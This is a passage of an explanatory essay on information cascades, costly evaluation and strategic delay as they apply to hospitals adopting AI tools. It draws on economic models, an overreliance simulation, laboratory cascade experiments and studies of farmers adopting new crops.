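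Hospitals also differ in what they need. In the 1992 and 1996 models, a tool that is good for one hospital is good for all, which holds for general results but not for local ones. If a cancer hospital refuses a tool, a children's hospital can't tell whether the tool is bad or just unsuitable for cancer patients. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) describes an outcome in which the record of past choices never settles the question for anyone, and people of each type keep splitting between the two options forever. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* argues that when there are more than two possibilities about the tool, people's preferences affect whether they learn the truth.

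In the basic model, each hospital sees who refused as well as who adopted, but buyers of AI have more trouble learning about refusals. A developer advertises its customers and has no reason to list the hospitals that tried the product and sent it back. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which people see only the number of adoptions and don't know how many others decided before them. In that model, everyone in a large population eventually adopts, whether or not the product is good. People who know roughly how many others decided before them can do better, because a short customer list for an old product suggests that many others looked at it and declined.

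Even if each hospital learns the trial result of the hospital just before it, wrong cascades still form and can last forever. Earlier hospitals' choices eventually outweigh a hospital's own result and its neighbour's together as easily as they would outweigh its own result alone.

Pilots can also keep hospitals from learning from each other's choices. Suppose hospitals can adopt a tool fully, refuse it, or adopt it halfway, and that big mistakes do disproportionately more harm than small ones. If each hospital's trial has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer (p = 0.7), the first hospital picks the halfway option whatever its trial showed, and so does every hospital after it. Their choices then reveal nothing about their trial results, so in this respect three options are worse than two. With five options, hospitals move up or down the scale with their evidence, and the group ends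 up much closer to the truth. Unlike the halfway option in this model, a real pilot also produces new evidence, which helps other hospitals if somebody writes it up.

### Seeing what happened to earlier adopters

Diners can see which restaurant is full more easily than whether people enjoyed the meal. Hospitals might hope to see a sepsis alarm's results as well as who adopted it, and those results would correct many wrong cascades, but not all. The 2021 review gives an example in which one option is worth either 1 or −1 and another either 2 or −2. If early adopters try the first option and everyone sees that it is worth 1, later adopters may stay with it and never find out whether the second is worth 2. Similarly, a hospital satisfied with its current alarm has little reason to try a competing one.

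In other settings, people see others' results without knowing who used what. Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, found that whether people then choose correctly depends largely on the purpose of the innovation. If it may raise the rate of success, people who see enough results eventually adopt it when it works and reject it when it doesn't. If it saves money but gives somewhat worse results, they keep making mistakes however many results they see.

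Suppose a field treated with a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant fails 10% of the time. Half a teaspoon is cheaper, but the field then fails either 20% of the time, which is worth the saving, or 30%, which isn't. If 80% of farmers would use the half teaspoon when the lower rate is true, and 40% when the higher one is, the overall failure rate is 18% in both cases (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%, or 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%). A farmer who sees only the neighbours' harvests therefore sees the same share of ruined fields either way, and can't tell from them which rate is true. A good harvest might mean that the half teaspoon works, or that the neighbour didn't use it.

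A sepsis alarm is meant to improve results, so it is the easier case. Much AI is sold to save labour, such as software that drafts letters to patients or reads a scan that a second radiologist would otherwise read. A hospital that sees another hospital's error rate, but doesn't know whether that hospital uses such software, is in the same position as the farmer. This would be a good reason to make hospitals disclose which AI systems they use, even if they disclose nothing about how well the systems work.

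Later adopters often cannot see how well a system worked for earlier ones. *Informational Cascades in It Adoption* notes that the return on an information system is hard to measure and can take years to appear, while managers have to decide now. It also advises managers to ask whether an early adopter has any interest in telling them the truth. Results may be even harder to see with AI, because a harmful error can go unnoticed, and an organisation that notices one may fear a lawsuit if it speaks up.

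### A herd of unknown age

So far each hospital has known the whole history. In practice it may know only that the last few hospitals in its region bought the tool. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies people who see only how many of the last few others took a risky option. Some people know for certain whether the option is good, some would take it in any case, and the rest are uninformed. The uninformed take it only when everyone they can see has taken it.

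Such copying usually makes a herd more informative here, as long as people see at least two earlier choices, whereas in the basic model it makes a herd less informative. Copying keeps a run of adoptions going, so the three adoptions a hospital sees are more likely to be the end of a long run. A long run includes more hospitals that knew the truth, any of which might have ended it by refusing. For example, suppose one hospital in five knows the truth and half of all hospitals want the tool regardless. By the paper's formula, seeing three adoptions multiplies the odds that the tool is good by about 1.7 if uninformed hospitals never copy and by 2.4 if they always do.

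The effect can reverse if hospitals learn about the tool only from others that use it or from their own inside knowledge. A hospital that adopts the tool when nobody nearby uses it must then know that it is good, so its adoption is strong evidence. Copying makes such adoptions rarer because it keeps the tool in use nearby. This loss outweighs the benefit of longer runs if few hospitals know the truth and most would adopt the tool anyway.

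Hospitals adopting AI may realistically not know how old a herd is. Antić and Pei's other assumption is harder to accept. Herds in their model stay reliable because informed hospitals keep arriving and acting on what they know. In the basic model, nobody knows for certain which choice is right, and once a cascade starts, hospitals' choices no longer reveal their evidence. Antić and Pei's result therefore supports copying where a fair number of hospitals still evaluate systems properly, but not where almost none do.

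### Counting one piece of evidence many times

These hospitals all know that others may be copying and allow for it. Someone who forgets about copying will treat ten adoptions as ten trials with good results. At p = 0.7, each good result multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 2.33, so they would put the chance that it is bad at about 1 in 4,800. If the run began with two adoptions, the correct chance is 1 in 4.

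Treating copied decisions as independent also removes the fragility that lets a cascade correct itself. A hospital that allows for copying needs one adverse report before it pays attention to its own bad trial. A hospital that treats ten adopters as independent evidence needs nine, and the number rises with each new adopter. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people decide without looking at others. If people have a roughly accurate idea of how common copying is, these independent decisions eventually lead the crowd to the right answer. If people underestimate copying, the crowd can become certain of the wrong answer. If they overestimate it, opinion swings back and forth indefinitely, because a few dissenters seem to outweigh a long run of adopters.

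Adopters can share a source without having copied each other. If ten hospitals each read the same benchmark and bought the winner, their choices together provide only one piece of evidence. If the benchmark is right 70% of the time, so are the ten hospitals as a group. Asking the same AI model for a recommendation has the same effect. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adapts the 1992 model to this situation. Some people in the queue have an ordinary private signal, the others all have the same signal from one AI, and nobody can see which kind of person made any given choice.

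If the AI is less accurate than people's own signals, its users soon follow the crowd, and its verdict never becomes public. Wang finds that wrong cascades are more likely than in the 1992 model when more than half the people use the AI. If only a small share use it, wrong cascades can become less likely, because later people suspect that a run of identical choices repeats the same information and rely on their own evidence for longer.

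If the AI is much more accurate than the private signals, a user whose AI advises against the crowd's choice will follow the AI. The others will realise why, and everyone will follow the AI from then on. The crowd is then wrong as often as the AI is, even if the private signals could have added useful information. With private signals that are right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would leave the crowd wrong 10% of the time, compared with 25% in the basic cascade, but 25 published trials would do far better.

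Between those two cases, a better AI can make the crowd worse. In Wang's example, where one person in ten uses the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by nearly four percentage points when the AI's accuracy passes 84.5%, because people then stop adding their own evidence after the AI's verdict comes out. The AI's accuracy has to rise by almost another four points before the crowd is as reliable as it was before the jump. The same could happen with a benchmark that buyers trust a little more each year, if they rely less on their own trials as a result.

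## What happens when evaluation is costly and deployers can wait for others?

In the basic cascade model, every hospital gets its trial result for free, so at least two hospitals act on their own evidence before the copying starts. In practice, silent trials cost money, and a hospital will first consider whether the result could change its decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if all trials are equally accurate, only the first hospital has a reason to pay for one.

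Suppose a hundred hospitals decide in turn whether to adopt a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. A right choice is worth 1 to a hospital and a wrong choice is worth 0. Each hospital sees what the earlier ones chose and can buy one trial, which costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first hospital would get 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by testing, so it tests and acts on the result.

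The second hospital can copy the first for free and be right 70% of the time. If it bought a trial and the result agreed with the first hospital's choice, it would do what it would have done anyway. If the result disagreed, the two results would cancel out and leave even odds, so switching would be no better than copying. The trial is therefore worth nothing to the second hospital, and it won't buy one. The third hospital can work out that the two adoptions reflect only one trial, so it is in the same position as the second, as is every later hospital.

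| Arrangement | Trials | Accuracy | Total for 100 hospitals, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| The first tests and the rest copy | 1 | 70% | 69.9 |
| Trials are free, but only choices are visible | 100 | 75% in the long run | about 75.2 |
| Eleven results published before anyone chooses | 11 | 92% | about 91.1 |
| Thirty-one results published before anyone chooses | 31 | 99% | about 95.9 |

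Ten extra trials would cost 1 and gain the group more than 22 through better decisions. At this price, the best number of trials is 31. Without an agreement to share the cost, the group runs only one trial. If the price per trial rose above 0.2, it would run none, because the first hospital would do better to guess than to pay for a trial.

Publishing results helps when hospitals already have them, but here the first hospital's choice reveals its result and the others have none to publish. Halving the cost of a trial would not help either, because a later hospital would still pay 0.05 for a trial that brings it no benefit. Somebody has to pay the later hospitals' whole cost or commission the trials for all of them.

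Trial costs also weaken the safeguard that an occasional overwhelming result provides when trials are free. A hospital has to pay for its trial before it knows how strong the result will be, and the more reliable earlier adopters' choices look, the less likely the trial is to change its decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe three models that reach this conclusion. In one of them, by Burguet and Vives, buyers choose how precise their evidence will be, and the group converges on the truth only if a little extra precision costs almost nothing.

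### Hospitals that differ in skill, caution or size

The second hospital's trial is worthless only because it is exactly as accurate as the first. Suppose instead that the second hospital has a strong research team whose trial is right 85% of the time. Testing then raises the hospital's accuracy by 0.15 at a cost of 0.1, so it tests and follows its own result. Every later hospital copies it, and the total rises from 69.9 to about 84.7.

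A cautious second hospital may also run its own trial, and so may catch a mistaken adoption. Suppose it treats frail patients, so that it gains 1 from a good tool and loses 2 from a bad one. If the first hospital has adopted, adopting without testing is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 to the second. Testing, and adopting only after a good result, is worth 0.49 − 0.18 = 0.31 before subtracting the test's cost of 0.1, so the second hospital tests. If it then adopts, a third hospital with the same patients would adopt even after a bad result of its own, so it has no reason to test. If the first hospital refuses the tool, the second refuses too without testing, because even a good result would leave no better than an even chance that the tool is good, and so a mistaken refusal is not corrected.

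A buyer's size matters only if the buyer can run a longer test, because a trial that can't change a decision is worth nothing however many hospitals the decision covers. Two trials together can override the first hospital's result, which raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. The gain is worth 0.084 per hospital and the two trials cost 0.2, so a single hospital wouldn't run them, but a chain of three would.

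Hospitals may also misread what the first one did, for example by mistaking a signed contract for a working installation. Suppose they all rely on the same news report, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. A hospital that follows it is right 66% of the time, compared with 70% if it runs its own trial. It still prefers to copy, because the trial costs more than the extra accuracy is worth. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in this situation the few who don't copy are better informed than the majority.

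Asking an earlier adopter for its reasons doesn't fully solve the problem if the conversation takes even a little time, because at some point it becomes easier to follow without asking. Making it moderately hard to find out what others chose can help, because early hospitals then rely on their own trials instead of looking, and later hospitals have better evidence when they copy them.

### Waiting to see who goes first

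Hospitals rarely decide in a fixed order. A hospital that has run an encouraging trial can adopt now or wait a few months to see whether others do. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied investors in this position in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. Each investor has a private reason for optimism and would like to know how many others have one.

Suppose two hospitals have each run a trial of the same AI tool and kept the result to themselves. Each trial is right 70% of the time. Before the trials, the tool was equally likely to be good or bad. A hospital gains 0.4 by adopting a good tool and loses 0.6 by adopting a bad one. A hospital with a bad result doesn't adopt. One with a good result expects to gain 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 by adopting today.

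If it waits and sees the other hospital adopt, it knows that both trials went well. The tool is then 84% likely to be good, and adopting is worth about 0.245. If the other hospital had a bad result, the odds are even and adopting would lose 0.10 on average, so waiting would have avoided a mistake. Given its own good result, there is a 58% chance that the other hospital had one too. Suppose the delay reduces any gain by 10%. If the other hospital were certain to adopt immediately after a good result, waiting would be worth 0.58 × 0.245 × 0.9, or about 0.128, compared with 0.10 for adopting immediately.

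But if both wait, neither learns anything. The only stable pattern in which they behave alike is for each to adopt immediately with a probability of about 78% after a good result. Waiting and adopting are then both worth 0.10, which is what each hospital could expect if it couldn't see the other. Lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University give the general result that delay uses up all the gains from watching others. Two hospitals with good results also have about a 5% chance of both waiting, in which case each takes the other's inaction as a bad sign and neither ever adopts.

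When there are many investors, hardly anyone invests at first. Once enough have acted for the rest to infer whether the project is good, investment either surges or collapses. Patient investors almost never invest in a bad project in large numbers, but they sometimes all pass up a good one. According to Chamley and Gale, adding more players eventually only increases the number who delay. The risk of a collapse disappears if each round of decisions takes long enough. In the example, both hospitals would adopt immediately if they would lose more than about 30% of the gain by waiting. So there is more reason to expect buyers to wait for each other if they can reconsider next month than if their budgets come round once a year.

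Delay takes a different form when some hospitals evaluate more accurately than others. The hospital with the most accurate trial has the least to learn from others, so it moves first, and the others wait for it and then follow immediately. From outside, this looks like a long hesitation followed by sudden agreement, but that agreement is based on one hospital's result. If hospitals can see how much others invest in evaluation, a weak evaluation team becomes an advantage, because nobody expects that hospital to go first.

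### Learning from use

Sometimes hospitals have no trial results to reveal, and the evidence comes from using the system. Economists model this with a slot machine that has two arms, a safe one with a known payout and a risky one that may be better or worse. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) gives several players the same machine and lets them watch each other's results. Each player would like the others to pull the risky arm, so they free ride. But there is also an encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today because good early results would persuade others to experiment tomorrow, and the first player would learn from their results too.

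Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built a simpler version in which a bad system never succeeds, so one success proves that the system is good. They give the example of health authorities that share their results on a new drug. Until a success arrives, everyone gradually becomes more pessimistic, and the question is when they stop testing.

Let s be the payoff from the safe option, g the average payoff from a good risky one, and μ the rate at which the players discount the future divided by the rate at which a good system produces successes. If N players cooperate, they should stop when the chance that the system is good falls to

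μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, this comes to 1/(N + 2). A hospital on its own gives up when the chance that the system is good falls to a third, while fifty cooperating hospitals continue until it falls to one in 52. If the fifty each act in their own interest and all behave alike, they also give up at a third, having run no more tests in total than one hospital would have run alone. If the chance starts at one half, they abandon a good system half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for the cooperating hospitals.

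Hospitals also test the new system more slowly, because as pessimism grows, each uses it for only part of its work and leaves the rest of the testing to others. Keller and colleagues found that players do better by taking turns, and that the more evenly they share the burden, the faster they learn. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) found that when two players have unequal skill, the total amount of experimentation is still the same in every equilibrium, though the expected speed of learning differs.

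This model has no encouragement effect because a pioneer can get others to experiment only by succeeding, and after a success it already knows all it needs to know. Evidence on AI systems mostly comes in small pieces, some good and some bad, which is closer to Bolton and Harris's model. A pioneer may therefore benefit from getting others to experiment.

A contract can give players the missing incentive to do the work. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) adds a prize for the player who makes the discovery. If the other players share too much of the benefit, everyone leaves the work to someone else. If a rival's discovery hurts them, players keep working on hopeless projects for fear of losing. An intermediate division of the benefit leads to the right amount of effort, even when players can't see how hard the others are working.

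### Hidden results can keep the testing going

In these models everyone sees everyone else's results. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. They found that the players never experiment less than they would if results were public, and sometimes experiment more.

Suppose two hospitals take turns deciding whether to use a tool that has a 50% chance of being good. Each use costs 1. A good tool yields a benefit of 4 half the time, and a bad one never yields any. The hospitals value a payoff half as much if it comes one round later.

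If results are public and the first use fails, the chance that the tool is good drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Another use would lose 1/3 on average, and the possible gains from continuing after a success add back only 1/6, so both hospitals stop after one attempt. If results are private, the second hospital doesn't know that the first attempt failed, so it still puts the chance at 1/2 and tries the tool too. If both attempts fail, the hospitals stop after two, which is also the number that would be best for them jointly.

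A hospital that sees another carry on using a tool may also suspect that the other has had a success, and so keep testing longer itself. Each can exploit that suspicion by carrying on after a failure so that the other will keep testing. This can lead to too much experimentation as well as too little. The May 2026 revision of *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) shows that if players draw reasonable inferences and don't randomise, the number of failed attempts before they stop is at most two below the joint optimum and never more than twice that optimum.

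This is a second argument for secrecy. The first is that hospitals that can't read each other's tests have to buy their own. But the second argument depends on hospitals dropping a tool once they lose faith in it, so that others can take continued use as a sign of confidence. Other hospitals learn much less from continued use when a hospital keeps a tool because its contract runs for five years. The players also never talk to each other, and they bear the whole loss from a failed attempt, whereas patients bear much of the harm when a hospital experiments with a bad alarm.

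### When is waiting prudent?

A hospital that waits for others may be free riding, but it may also be right to hold off on something that could hurt people. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that if society learns about a technology's risks over time, gradual adoption is best, and that firms will not adopt at the best pace on their own if they don't bear all the damage they cause.

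This assumes that time alone brings the information. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, studies the case where harms come to light only through use. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 3, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 40%, adopting loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the harm is real, and if society can then withdraw the technology, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average. This outweighs the first-period loss, so society should adopt at once.

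If it can't withdraw the technology, it should be more careful. In the same example, even with a 30% chance of harm, at which adoption is beneficial on average from the start, the best course is to begin with about 60% of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. Gans attributes the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to their assumption that people learn something by waiting even if nobody uses the technology.

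Whether delay is prudent thus depends on what the deployer learns during it. A hospital can learn from a silent trial of a sepsis alarm before adopting it, but if every hospital waits for the others, none of them learns anything, and their patients go without whatever help the alarm would have given. Gans's planner also decides for everyone, so unlike a single hospital, it takes into account what one adopter's bad experience would teach the rest.

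Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Some side effects appear only when a technology has both reached a certain scale and been around for long enough. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows or how much it cares about harm, and who can't reverse an expansion. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to speed up a firm that grows more slowly than the cap, because the firm is keeping the option to stop if bad news arrives. The model has only one firm, though, so no firm in it can wait to learn from another's mistakes.

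*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a single buyer's options of deploying now, waiting and running a limited pilot. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm. Deploying now earns money immediately but may leave the firm with an outdated system, which waiting avoids. A pilot gives up some current value to learn about the firm's own operations. If that learning is valuable enough, the best plan is to pilot early and commit later. Waiting for other people's evaluations doesn't replace a pilot, because nobody else can supply these local results.

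### A simulation of people who stop checking

Staff inside an organisation face a smaller version of the same choice each time an AI system gives them an answer. They can check it or follow colleagues who don't. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users over 100 steps. At each step, a user gets a task and does it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the AI's answer. Users learn how good the AI is only when they verify, and they tend to overrate answers they accept unchecked.

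To measure overreliance, Biswas scored each wrong answer that a user accepted unchecked as 1, each partly right answer accepted unchecked as 0.5, and everything else as 0, then averaged the results. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the score was about 0.30. Letting users learn from their peers' experience brought their opinions of the AI closer together but left the average about the same. Biswas then let users see when their contacts accepted answers unchecked, and made doing the same more attractive as more contacts did it. Overreliance rose to about 0.51, and the share of tasks on which users checked the answer fell from 29% to under 1%.

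The rise occurs because Biswas's rules make unchecked use more appealing to the simulated users when others do it. The users don't infer that their colleagues must know something, as people in an information cascade would. The simulation therefore shows how far such a tendency could spread, but not whether people have it. It models individual users of a system already in place, with no purchasing decisions or committees, so it is not evidence about how organisations behave.

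Biswas also tried three remedies, starting from a case with overreliance at 0.49 and verification at 4%. Making peers' verification visible and attractive raised verification to 100% and cut overreliance to zero, but in that run, seeing others check influenced users more than three times as strongly as seeing them not check. Weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. Reducing the influence of unchecked use by 40% lowered overreliance to 0.39. Making checks easier raised verification only to 12% and did not improve users' decisions overall.

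Lowering the cost of checking did little once unchecked use had become the norm, but it may matter a good deal before then. When Biswas varied all the settings for a poor AI and hard tasks, the cost of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor.

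## Have people copied without checking in laboratory experiments and with earlier technologies?

Cascades form in the laboratory, though less reliably than the theory predicts. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark and one light. The experimenters rolled a die to pick an urn and kept the choice hidden. Six students then took turns in random order. Each privately looked at one ball from the urn and guessed which urn it was, and an assistant announced the guess to the others. A correct guess earned $2.

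A ball points to the right urn two-thirds of the time, so, like a hospital's silent trial, it gives useful evidence that can be wrong. If the first two students both guess the light urn, each based on their own ball, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the light urn. If the third student then draws a dark ball, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so that student should still guess light. In the basic version of the experiment, the early guesses were lopsided enough in 56 rounds to make a cascade the sensible response, and one formed in 41 of them (73%).

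The students may not have worked any of this out. In this design, someone who goes with the majority, counting his own ball as one vote, makes the same guesses as someone who applies Bayes' rule. Groups of six are also too small to show how long a cascade lasts. In longer queues, players quite often break cascades by trusting their own ball over a run of identical guesses, and new cascades then form.

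### Paying for evidence and clinging to it

Players in Anderson and Holt's experiment drew their balls for free. If players must pay for evidence, theory predicts that only the first will buy any and that everyone else will copy. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) tested this by letting players decide whether to pay a small fee for evidence. They bought more than the theory predicts, although they bought less once a cascade was under way.

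Kübler and Weizsäcker explain this by the limits on how far back people reason through earlier players' choices. A player who doesn't buy a signal has to trust that the previous player had a good reason for her guess, and that reason may have depended on trusting the player before her. The researchers estimated that people follow only short chains of such reasoning, and that their inferences get noisier with each step. Someone who isn't sure that the others knew what they were doing has a reason to buy his own signal.

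People who already have a signal also tend to stick to it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and calculated which choice would have earned each player the most, given how the other players actually behaved. When players would have earned more by following the others against their own signal, most didn't. The average player went against her signal only if the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, though anything better than even odds would have been enough.

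Part of that apparent reluctance came from how Weizsäcker measured it. He judged how good each choice was partly by how often it had turned out right in the data. If a situation came up only a dozen times, luck could make a player's signal look worse than it was, and a player who sensibly followed it would seem stubborn. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, instead used the true probabilities, which the players knew. They also simulated players who made random mistakes but had no bias towards their own signals, and Weizsäcker's method still made them look biased.

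Ziegelmeyer and colleagues analyzed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants and found that players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's study. Players still favored their own signal, but less than Weizsäcker had found. They followed others once the odds against their own signal reached about 1.6 to 1, rather than 2 to 1. This caution lost them little, as they earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought when following others was best, compared with 93% when following their own signal was best.

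*Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) raises a further doubt about Weizsäcker's result. A player who should contradict her own signal often has less to gain from choosing correctly, so she may choose less carefully. But the paper's own experiment supports his result. People valued private information more than information from others, partly because they didn't expect others to apply Bayes' rule. This fits Kübler and Weizsäcker's explanation well.

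Both habits would help a group of hospitals. In the basic cascade model, with free trials that are right 70% of the time, the crowd is right about 75% of the time, partly because hospitals facing even odds choose at random. A hospital that needs odds of 1.6 or 2 to 1 before it overrules its own trial would instead follow the trial and so reveal its result. The crowd would then be right about 84.5% of the time. The hospital would lose nothing by doing this, because at even odds both choices are equally good.

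The gain is larger when trials cost money. In the earlier example of a hundred hospitals, with trials at 0.1 each, only the first hospital tests and the group's total is 69.9. Suppose instead that each hospital buys a trial and follows its own result until one choice has been made by two more hospitals than the other, and the rest then copy. The group buys about three and a half trials on average, and its total rises to about 83.6.

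That is still well short of the 95.9 that 31 published trials would bring. Kübler and Weizsäcker report that people bought too many signals, meaning more than was in each buyer's own interest. A group can do that and still have far too few signals for its own good. Their result weakens the prediction that almost nobody will check, but it doesn't show that people check enough.

### Whom people follow

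In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) made checking take effort instead of a fee. They showed 600 people online a series of grids, each with 225 orange and purple balls and five more balls of one colour than the other. Anyone who counted could be certain which colour led. People offered $1.25 for a correct answer were right 69% of the time, and people offered five cents were right 63% of the time.

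Another 393 people then did a similar task for 50 cents per correct answer. They knew that after counting they would see the guess of somebody from the first group and could then change their own. They could have left most of the work to that person, but they counted about as carefully as the best-paid people in the first group, who saw nobody else's guess. Of those who spent at least ten seconds counting, only 20% changed their answer when the other person's guess contradicted it.

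They were much worse at judging whom to rely on. Only 55% thought the better-paid people were more accurate. When a well-paid person and a badly paid person disagreed, participants gave more weight to the well-paid one 42% of the time. They also spent less time counting when their partner was badly paid, even though they had more reason to count for themselves. A hospital that makes the same mistake would give a small clinic's adoption as much weight as that of a university hospital with a reputation to protect.

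These participants had to count before they saw anyone else's guess. A hospital usually sees who has adopted a system before deciding whether to test it, so it can more easily skip the testing.

*Are Longer Cascades More Stable?* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2005) compared cascade games from several laboratories and found that players were more willing to follow larger crowds. In theory, crowd size should not matter once a cascade has started, because later members only copy and add no information. Some of the extra trust is probably justified, since real players sometimes act on their own signals during a cascade, so each extra follower provides a little information. The rest may come from mistaking copies for evidence.

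Players in another experiment also did badly because of this mistake. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people guess at the same time, then another four, and so on. Each person sees the guesses of the earlier groups but not those of the other three in the same group. Suppose everyone in the second group uses the first group's guesses. Someone in the third group who adds up all eight guesses then counts the first four five times, once directly and once through each person in the second group. To correct for this, the person has to shift their own guess away from the first group's guesses. Hardly anyone did, and on average the players would have done much better by ignoring everyone before them. Hospitals that all buy in the same budget round, after looking at the same customer list,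 are in a similar position.

Experience may help. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in cascade games, using more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging the quality of the evidence behind other people's choices. But Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that finance professionals sometimes follow others' wrong choices against their own signals.

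Copying can also improve decisions. Agranov and colleagues put people in groups of eight and had them guess the colour of an urn 20 times in a row. Each person got a new signal every round, which was right 60% of the time. In one version everyone could see everyone's signals. In another they could also see everyone's past guesses, which added no information because the signals were already public. People still guessed better when they saw the past guesses, and relied on them mostly when the signals were close to evenly split. It seems others had done some of the adding up of signals for them. A hospital without a statistician might benefit in the same way from seeing what better-equipped hospitals concluded from the same published test.

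Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when people could see one another's guesses but not the signals, though they did better when the signals were public too. This is what one would expect if choices carry only limited information, however many people make them.

All of these players were individuals who spent about an hour on a puzzle whose rules the experimenters had explained. They knew how accurate their signals were, and a signal cost pennies or took a little effort. Curiosity and distrust lead people to buy a cheap signal, but are less likely to persuade a hospital to approve a large expense. These experiments are better evidence of how people use information they already have than of how much they would pay for it.

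### Farmers and their neighbours

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer from behaviour why people adopted something. Free riding and copying have opposite effects on behaviour. A farmer who free rides plants less of a new seed when he expects more of his neighbours to try it this year, because he can learn from their results. A farmer who copies plants more when more of his neighbours have already planted it. But a farmer may also plant more because he saw that a neighbour's harvest was good, which isn't blind copying. Researchers therefore have to determine whether people responded to others' choices or to the results of those choices.

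Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, studied a nationally representative panel of rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds first reached them. Not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to planting them, but the barrier fell as farmers gained experience. Both a farmer's own experience and his neighbours' experience made the seeds more profitable for him. But farmers did not fully take into account how much the village would learn from their planting, so they experimented less than would have been best for the village as a whole.

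This is the kind of free riding that the theory predicts. The main weakness of the evidence is that neighbours share weather, soil and suppliers. Following the same household over several years removes permanent differences such as soil quality, but a run of good local conditions can still be mistaken for learning. The data also record only who lived in each village, so they don't show who talked to whom.

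Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, gives some idea of how much the ability to learn about the new seeds was worth to farmers. Before the seeds arrived, farmers with a primary education had about 10% higher profits than farmers with the same assets and no schooling. Eleven years later, in the states where farming had changed most, the difference was 40%. Schools had not taught these farmers about the new seeds, so Rosenzweig infers that schooling made them faster learners.

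Farmers can learn from their neighbours' results only if those results also apply to their own land. *Social Learning in a Heterogeneous Population* (Kaivan Munshi, 2004) compared wheat and rice growers during the Green Revolution. The new rice varieties were more sensitive to local growing conditions than the new wheat, so a rice farmer could learn less from the field next door. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers responded less and experimented more on their own land. In the terms used for AI systems, results were general for wheat and local for rice. The comparison is imperfect because rice and wheat also grow in different regions, but it shows that people test less themselves when others' tests can replace their own.

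For *Learning about a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2010) asked farmers in southern Ghana who they got advice from while pineapple was spreading there as an export crop. The farmers followed results, changing the amount of fertiliser they used on pineapple to match that of advisers who had done surprisingly well. They showed no such pattern with maize and cassava, which they already knew how to grow. However, the study covered only a few villages, and pineapple growers who talk to each other may also share buyers and suppliers, which could make their fertiliser use similar.

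For *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) interviewed about 200 farmers in villages where a charity had introduced sunflower as a cash crop. They asked each farmer how many friends and relatives were growing it. Farmers who knew a few growers were more likely to grow sunflower than those who knew none, but beyond roughly ten, each additional grower made a farmer less likely to plant it. Copying alone would not produce that fall, but free riding could, because a farmer with many friends trying the crop can wait and learn most of what he needs by watching them.

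Farmers who knew more about the crop were also less sensitive to what others did, as one would expect if others' choices served mainly as information. However, the evidence comes from a single survey, so Bandiera and Rasul couldn't observe the decisions over time. Some farmers who already grew sunflower may have made friends with other growers for that reason. The farmers with very large circles of growers may also differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't capture.

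### Oil companies waiting for a neighbour's well

Oil exploration is probably the best natural test of free riding, because wells are expensive and their results are useful to companies with drilling rights next door. The US government leases blocks of seabed in the Gulf of Mexico to oil companies, which lose a block if they don't start work on it within a fixed term, usually five years. Oil fields often extend across block boundaries, so a company can learn something about its own block by letting a neighbour drill first.

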